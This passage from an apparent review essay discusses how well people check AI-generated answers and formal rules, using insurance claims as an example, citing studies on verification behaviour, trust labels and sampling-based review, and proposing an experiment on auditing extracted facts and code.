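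Working through examples may not help reviewers much. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this with 55 people, who had only two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group only read the rules. Two others had to draw plans that obeyed the rules before answering, and one of these received feedback on whether its plans did. The groups that drew plans scored 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for the group that only read the rules, a difference small enough to be chance. They also took 36 and 40 minutes instead of 20. Without feedback, about a third of the plans people drew broke the rules.

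These experiments used abstract games and mostly untrained people, so an insurance specialist reviewing familiar rules might do much better. Still, the results contradict the idea that rules are easy to check just because they are explicit. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers whose authors claimed that people could interpret their logical rules, and found that none of those authors had tested the claim on anyone but themselves.

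### Whether people check at all

Participants in experiments check answers because that is their task, but ordinary users often don't. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with a chatbot and could also search the web. Many still relied on wrong answers, and whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots rather than on the answer. In *VizCopilot* (2025), people using a workplace chatbot checked less when a request felt simple, and they often misjudged which requests were simple.

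A label can also discourage checking. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examines AI-written study materials labeled "expert-verified" at a university. Students treated the label as a reason to trust the material without checking it themselves. This was sensible because they knew the expert who had checked it. But the label would look the same if the expert later had less time for each text, so the paper recommends recording who checked what, and when.

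For Ana's claim, such a record might read "Bill amounts compared with the originals by a clerk on 3 March; exclusions not reviewed". The next reader would learn much more from that than from "Valid" or "mathematically verified".

Whether formal records help is debatable. One argument in favour is that Ana's ten extracted facts and five lines of code give an auditor a few definite things to check, whereas a chain of thought may bury the same assumptions in several paragraphs. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) adds some support by highlighting a large experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they could see source citations or inconsistencies in the explanation.

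In the same experiment, however, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A program might have the same effect, particularly on someone who can't read it. This seems a reasonable guess, but Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between formulas and English, and none of these studies isolates the effect of a formal appearance on trust. A safer design would emphasize the links and intermediate values that people can check, rather than the fact that a solver accepted the answer.

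### Making the review manageable

Checking every answer can take a lot of staff time. Each insurance claim in InsClaimBench involves about 23 judgments. If checking each judgment took 20 seconds, a claim would take almost eight minutes, and an insurer with 1,000 claims a day would need 16 people checking them for eight hours a day.

Reviewing a reusable set of rules once saves work in the long run, but the review is still a lot of work. Amazon's system produced 1,467 rules from one 274-page document, and vetting one airline policy took hours. Any error the reviewers miss in a rule will affect every claim the rule applies to. The review also doesn't check the facts of each claim.

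Better presentation can make checking easier. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of AI coding tools answered questions about recorded runs faster and more accurately with a visual outline than with the raw log. For rules, Hurley and colleagues suggest that software show reviewers the edge cases. A negative payout, for instance, would alert even a clerk who can't read formulas. Software can also turn rules into English with fixed templates, which avoids the risk of a language model misdescribing them.

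An insurer could also review only a sample. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen answers, the error rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce an error-free sample only about 5% of the time. But this assumes the reviewer finds every error. A reviewer who finds 70% of them would need to check about 430 answers without finding an error to support the same conclusion.

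Random sampling measures the error rate but finds individual errors slowly. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes software that ranks extracted records by how suspicious they look, for example because a value is out of range or disagrees with other sources. In an artificial database where 15% of the records were wrong, reviewing the top 10% of the list found 64% of all errors, compared with 10% for a random selection. Most of the errors the checks missed had plausible values. An insurer would therefore want to review a ranked list to find errors and a random sample to estimate how many remain.

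### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have asked auditors to check extracted facts together with the code that an interpreter ran on them. Existing experiments cover parts of the task, usually with far more errors than a working system would produce. The share of faulty items was about 30% in the study of news articles, 90% in the arithmetic study and 100% in the study of query repair. People who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking, so they may do worse when only one answer in 50 is wrong.

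A better test would give insurance clerks and programmers real policies and claims, with a realistic time limit. Some would see only the answer and the source documents, some would also get a chain of thought, and others would get the extracted facts and the program, with or without links to the source. Half of each group would see a "verified" label. The planted errors should include a wrong amount, a missing exclusion, a misplaced excess and an answer written directly into the code. The researchers would record which errors people found, how many correct answers they rejected, how long they took and how confident they were.

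The study would need about 150 wrong answers per format to show reliably that a format raises detection from 60% to 75%. If one answer in ten is wrong, that means 1,500 answers per format, or 30 people reviewing 50 answers each. The number would be somewhat higher in practice because judgments by the same person are not independent.

The most informative result would be how often people find the missing exclusion. If people with the facts and program found it as often as people with only the policy, the time they saved would be a clear gain. If they found more wrong amounts but fewer missing exclusions, the facts and program would be drawing their attention away from the rest of the policy.
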